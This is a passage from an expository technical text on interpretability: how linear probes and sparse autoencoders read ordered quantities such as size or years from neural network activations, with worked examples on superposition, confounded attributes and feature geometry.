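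A readout perpendicular to **w** fixes this. The weights (1, −0.75) give 3 for A and 5 − 3 = 2 for B, which are the true sizes. But these weights have a length of 1.25, so random noise in the two units affects this readout 1.25 times as much as it affects the projection on **u**.

The table shows both costs for other amounts of overlap, assuming that sizes and ages are independent and normally distributed with the same spread.

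| Cosine between size and age | Pairs in the wrong order, without correction | Noise factor, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 25% | 7.09 |

When the cosine is 0.1, the uncorrected projection predicts size with an R² of 0.99, which most researchers would consider excellent. But it still reverses the order of 24% of pairs whose sizes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation.

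Leaks might explain why the magnitude probes of Yuchi and colleagues were no better than chance on very close numbers, but random noise would have the same effect, and they did not separate the two. They also trained probes to predict log₂(*a*/*b*) directly from the last hidden state. These were about as accurate overall as the probes for single numbers, so the hidden state encodes both which number is larger and how much larger it is.

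An analyst can find the corrected readout without knowing **w** by training a linear probe for size. The probe will come close to (1, −0.75) if ages vary independently of sizes in its training data and there is little noise. With more noise, the best fit removes only part of the leak.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, along which the layer stores it, from its probe vector, which is used to read it back. Here, size has the representation vector (1, 0) and the probe vector (1, −0.75), while age has the representation vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe vector (0, 1.25). The readout is exact because each probe vector is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. The two representation vectors need not be perpendicular.

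This makes the angle between two fitted probes hard to interpret. In the example, the representation vectors have a cosine of 0.6 and the probe vectors have a cosine of −0.6. So although Singh found nearly perpendicular probes for digits, months and sizes, the model may not store these orders along perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues prove that the ambiguity disappears if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, so analysts should report the probes' lengths along with the angle between them.

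### More quantities than dimensions

The same two units might also encode price, along (0, 1). If A has a price of 2 and B a price of 0, A's point moves to (3, 2). The corrected readout then gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for A, which is again below B's 2. No other readout would fix this, because it would have to be perpendicular to both the age and price directions, and the only such vector in a plane is (0, 0).

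Nonlinear methods can't always help either. The point (5, 4) could be an item with size 2, age 5 and price 0, or one with size 5, age 0 and price 4. The first is smaller than A and the second is larger, but both produce the same activations in the layer.

If every item has only one nonzero property, the ambiguity is gone. The point (5, 0) must then mean size 5, (3, 4) age 5, and (0, 4) price 4. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. It works only if few of the features are active at once.

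A linear readout still picks up leaks in this case, since an item of age 5 and size 0 has a projection of 3 on **u**. Networks can suppress small leaks with a ReLU unit and a negative bias, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls interference filtering. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(*x* − 0.5) removes every leak below 0.5. This suits yes-or-no features, but for an ordered quantity it also turns all true values below 0.5 into zero, so they can no longer be ranked.

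A network with too few dimensions can also drop a quantity it doesn't need. Wiles and Ollila's network with eight hidden units may have dropped the number of objects.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs when it stores *m* features and at most *k* of them are active on any input. If feature *j* has the value *zⱼ* and representation vector **a***ⱼ*, the reading for feature *i* with probe vector **b***ᵢ* is

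Σ *zⱼ* (**b***ᵢ* · **a***ⱼ*).

The term for *i* itself should equal *zᵢ*, and all the other terms are interference. Every reading must be within *ε* of the true value, for all values between −1 and 1.

| Method of reading features | Number of dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method | *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough |
| Linear readouts | *k*² log *m* is enough, and (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary |

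The first row is a 2006 result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The second row is new. In both cases *m* appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions. But with linear readouts, ten times as many active features require about a hundred times as many dimensions, compared with about ten times as many for the best nonlinear methods.

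The square arises because leaks add up. If *k* features can all leak in the same direction, each leak has to stay below *ε*/*k* to keep the total below *ε*. Random directions achieve this, but the number of dimensions they need grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, so it scales as *k*²/*ε*².

This matters because the next layer of a network starts with linear readouts. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout reduces the requirement by at most a constant factor. Neither changes which of two inputs produces the larger weighted sum, so a unit that can detect a feature with them could also detect it with a plain threshold. Garg and colleagues did not analyze two-layer decoders.

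They also did not discuss order, but the *ε*² in their construction shows how many more dimensions are needed to preserve it. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, errors just below 0.5 still leave the two values distinguishable. A quantity with ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 has gaps of 1/9, so its errors must stay below 1/18 to guarantee that neighbors keep their order. This limit is nine times as strict, so the construction needs 81 times as many dimensions. If *m* is large enough, the proven minimum for linear readouts grows almost as fast.

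These figures assume the worst combination of leaks and treat all features alike. A trained network could instead represent a few important quantities along directions that overlap little with any others, and pack the rest more tightly. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* identifies two number directions in Qwen with a cosine of −0.08 between them, which would fit such an arrangement.

### Units that respond to several things

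Individual units can be hard to interpret even when the directions are perpendicular. Suppose size lies along (1, 1)/√2 and age along (1, −1)/√2. Items A and B from the first example are now at (2.12, 2.12) and (4.95, −2.12) in the hidden layer. The first unit is more active for B, although A is larger, because age also increases its activity. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

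The layer loses no information in this example. Projecting on (1, 1)/√2 gives exactly 3 and 2, and the readout vector has length 1, so it does not amplify noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends separate tests for how the directions are arranged and how well a decoder recovers the features. A polysemantic unit does not by itself show that a layer is in superposition.

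Looking at directions instead of units solves this, but it fails if a nonlinearity has already acted on the mixture. If the two units were ReLUs, B's second activation would be 0 instead of −2.12, and the projection would give 3.5 for B, more than A's 3. This is less of a problem in the residual stream than among MLP neurons, because the residual stream doesn't clip negative values.

Units can also be polysemantic because of superposition, as in the networks of Adler and colleagues, where many units each belonged to the codes of several clauses.

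### Attributes that go together in the data

Some overlap comes from the data. Suppose an analyst fits a size probe to four tools with sizes 1 to 4 and four animals with sizes 6 to 9. A probe that detects only whether an item is an animal has no information about size within either category, but it will order all 16 mixed pairs correctly. Random guesses on the other 12 pairs would be right about half the time, giving about 22 correct out of 28, or 79%.

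Testing within categories shows that this probe relies on category, because its accuracy falls to 50%. A test set can also include small animals and large tools, so that category no longer predicts size.

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) studied correlated quantities in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They fitted partial least squares probes to questions about one attribute, such as a person's birth year, then applied each probe to questions about other attributes of 402 people and 777 places. The probe for the year a person started working predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

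To separate the attributes, they used partial correlation. If *ŷ* is the prediction, *y* the target and *z* the attribute that might confuse the probe, it is

*r*(*ŷ*, *y* | *z*) = [*r*(*ŷ*, *y*) − *r*(*ŷ*, *z*) *r*(*y*, *z*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*ŷ*, *z*)²)(1 − *r*(*y*, *z*)²)].

For example, suppose an area probe's predictions correlate at 0.5 with area and 0.8 with population, and area and population correlate at 0.57. The partial correlation with area, controlling for population, is then only 0.09, so nearly all of the probe's apparent success comes from population.

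In Llama 3.1 8B, the population probe had a partial correlation above 0.7 with population after controlling for area. The area probe's partial correlation was below 0.6 with area and above 0.4 with population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the model encodes well-known attributes more strongly and mixes less common ones with them.

The area probe may instead have picked up a general direction for the number the question asks about, since it was applied to activations from questions about population. This would be a shared magnitude code, not a confusion of two facts about one place. When the prompt contained only a name, the average correlation between a probe and other attributes fell only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.21, so the question can't account for all of the sharing. However, these averages also include the natural correlations between the attributes.

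Partial correlation, as used here, controls for one other attribute at a time, a limit that Takagi and colleagues acknowledge. There is also little independent variation to measure when two attributes are nearly the same. Birth year and the start of work have a rank correlation of 0.98 across 8,094 people, so only about 4% of the variance in one is independent of the other.

The same shortage limits a decorrelated test set. If the ranks follow a normal pattern, the older person started work later than the younger one in only about 6% of pairs. For area and population, the corresponding share is about 30%.

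The network itself may benefit from the overlap. If larger items are usually older, interference from age usually shifts the size reading in the right direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls this constructive interference and argues that weight decay can favor it, because filtering out interference requires larger weights. The overlap helps with typical pairs but can cause errors on exceptions like A and B. A test on decorrelated data would reveal these errors, but the model would be making them as well as the probe.

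Other numbers in a prompt can also influence the one a model is asked for. Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers before the real question and found that models' answers shifted toward the average of the examples, even after the researchers controlled for the correct answer. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. Probe readings taken at the final question mark also followed the examples. The task was to recall a single value, so the study does not show whether the effect makes comparisons less accurate. Shifting two values equally would leave their order unchanged.

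### Removing a direction

An analyst can also remove the unwanted direction from the activations, by subtracting each point's projection onto it, instead of correcting a readout. Removing **w** from the first example turns A into (1.92, −1.44) and B into (1.28, −0.96). Both points lie along (0.8, −0.6), 2.4 and 1.6 from the origin. This eliminates age and gives the correct order, but shrinks the gap in size from 1 to 0.8. The loss is the same as before, since the signal gets weaker while the noise stays the same.

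Removing a direction is riskier when the analyst estimates it from correlated data. Suppose each tool and animal has two coordinates, size and category, with category 0 for tools and 1 for animals. The tools average (2.5, 0) and the animals average (7.5, 1), so the averages differ by (5, 1). An analyst might take this difference as the category direction and remove it.

The tool of size 1 and the animal of size 6 differ by (5, 1), so they become the same point. Items can still be ordered by size within each category, but not across categories. Comparing tools and animals of the same size would give the right direction, (0, 1), if the data contained such pairs.

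The same problem affects experiments that remove a direction to test whether a model uses it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that changing one feature in superposition inevitably disturbs others that share its direction. A drop in accuracy after removal may therefore come from disturbing one of those other features. This is why it matters that Russin and colleagues checked that the removal left step-by-step answers largely intact.

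### Simple features can dominate

Overlap is easier to miss when one feature accounts for much more of a layer's variance than another. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks' outputs for both features were perfectly accurate on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

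The first two principal components showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. With only these two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which required at least four. Yet the hard feature was just as necessary for the task. Pushing activations along its direction changed its label without affecting the easy feature, and this took a smaller push than changing the easy feature's label.

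Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning explains part of the difference. The bias reversed in one experiment, where networks with residual connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although color was easier to learn.

Relations may be especially easy to overlook. In images with three objects, the networks had to classify properties of one object and determine whether the other two matched. The relations accounted for less variance than the simple properties at the last pooling layer, but the difference almost disappeared by the last hidden layer. These relations were categorical, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test "greater than".

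If a category moves activations ten times as far as an independent comparison does, a simplified description that captures 99% of the variance could leave out the comparison.

### Sparse autoencoders on ordered variables

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features when the analyst has no labels. It is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. From an activation vector **x**, it computes a long list of feature activations **z** = ReLU(**x**W), most of them zero, and tries to rebuild **x** as **z**D. Each row of D is a direction in the original layer. Training minimizes

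|**x** − **z**D|² + *λ*R(**z**),

where the second term penalizes having many active features.

This approach has some theoretical support. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers activations that are sums of at most *K* features from a fixed dictionary, where every such combination occurs. It proves that any other equally economical dictionary must sometimes use at least 2*K* features to describe an input. This difference can distinguish the true dictionary from the alternatives, but the argument is weaker when attributes are correlated, because some combinations are missing.

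The first term of the loss favors features with high variance, as Lampinen and colleagues note, so a weak relation code may get no feature of its own. This term can also cause features to blend. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that an autoencoder with too few features combines correlated ones, because reconstructing two features imperfectly can give a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly. In the paper's toy cases, an autoencoder with enough features recovered the true directions. Nobody knows how many features an autoencoder would need for a language model.

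*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent an ordered variable that the model encodes along a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the dimensions the curve occupies and is active at every point along the curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

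In theory, a curve that needs *k* dimensions can be captured if the cosines between the dictionary's directions are below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is 0.33 for two dimensions and 0.09 for six. In tests on artificial data containing circles, helices, line segments and other shapes, capture was best when about four features were active at a time.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with eight or sixteen times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They analyzed only the autoencoders that reconstructed more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week, adding features kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each concept's curve occupied. They concluded that current autoencoders dilute these curves across many features.

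Individual features responded to limited ranges. Most autoencoders trained on years had some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Neither kind can rank years by itself. For example, from 1987 to 1991 the last digit falls from 7 to 1 while the year rises.

Principal components of the same activations showed smooth curves, and the autoencoder can cut such a curve into pieces because it is trained to keep few features active. Features with preferred ranges are therefore weak evidence that the model's code consists of separate ranges. The same caution applies to the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found along the character-count curve, though their swaps within the curve's six dimensions did not depend on those features.

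Despite dilution, a reconstruction that is accurate enough preserves the curve and therefore the order, but a single feature reveals less of that order. Changing only one feature may also push the activations off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a reason that steering with single features is often unreliable.

They address this by grouping features after training. Grouping by similar direction worked poorly, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping by patterns of joint activity worked better. They fitted an Ising model, from physics, which scores each pair of features positively if they tend to be active together and negatively if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. Without labels, this recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, along with a previously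 unknown curve for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the pattern. They compared similarity measures on only three concepts, with three features each.

Grouping features also does not put them in order. If neighboring features overlap, as those for the 1950s and 1960s might, the analyst could arrange them in a chain by which ones are active together. The analyst would still need at least one comparison with a known answer to tell which end of the chain is earlier. If the features never overlap, joint activity cannot show which ones are neighbors.
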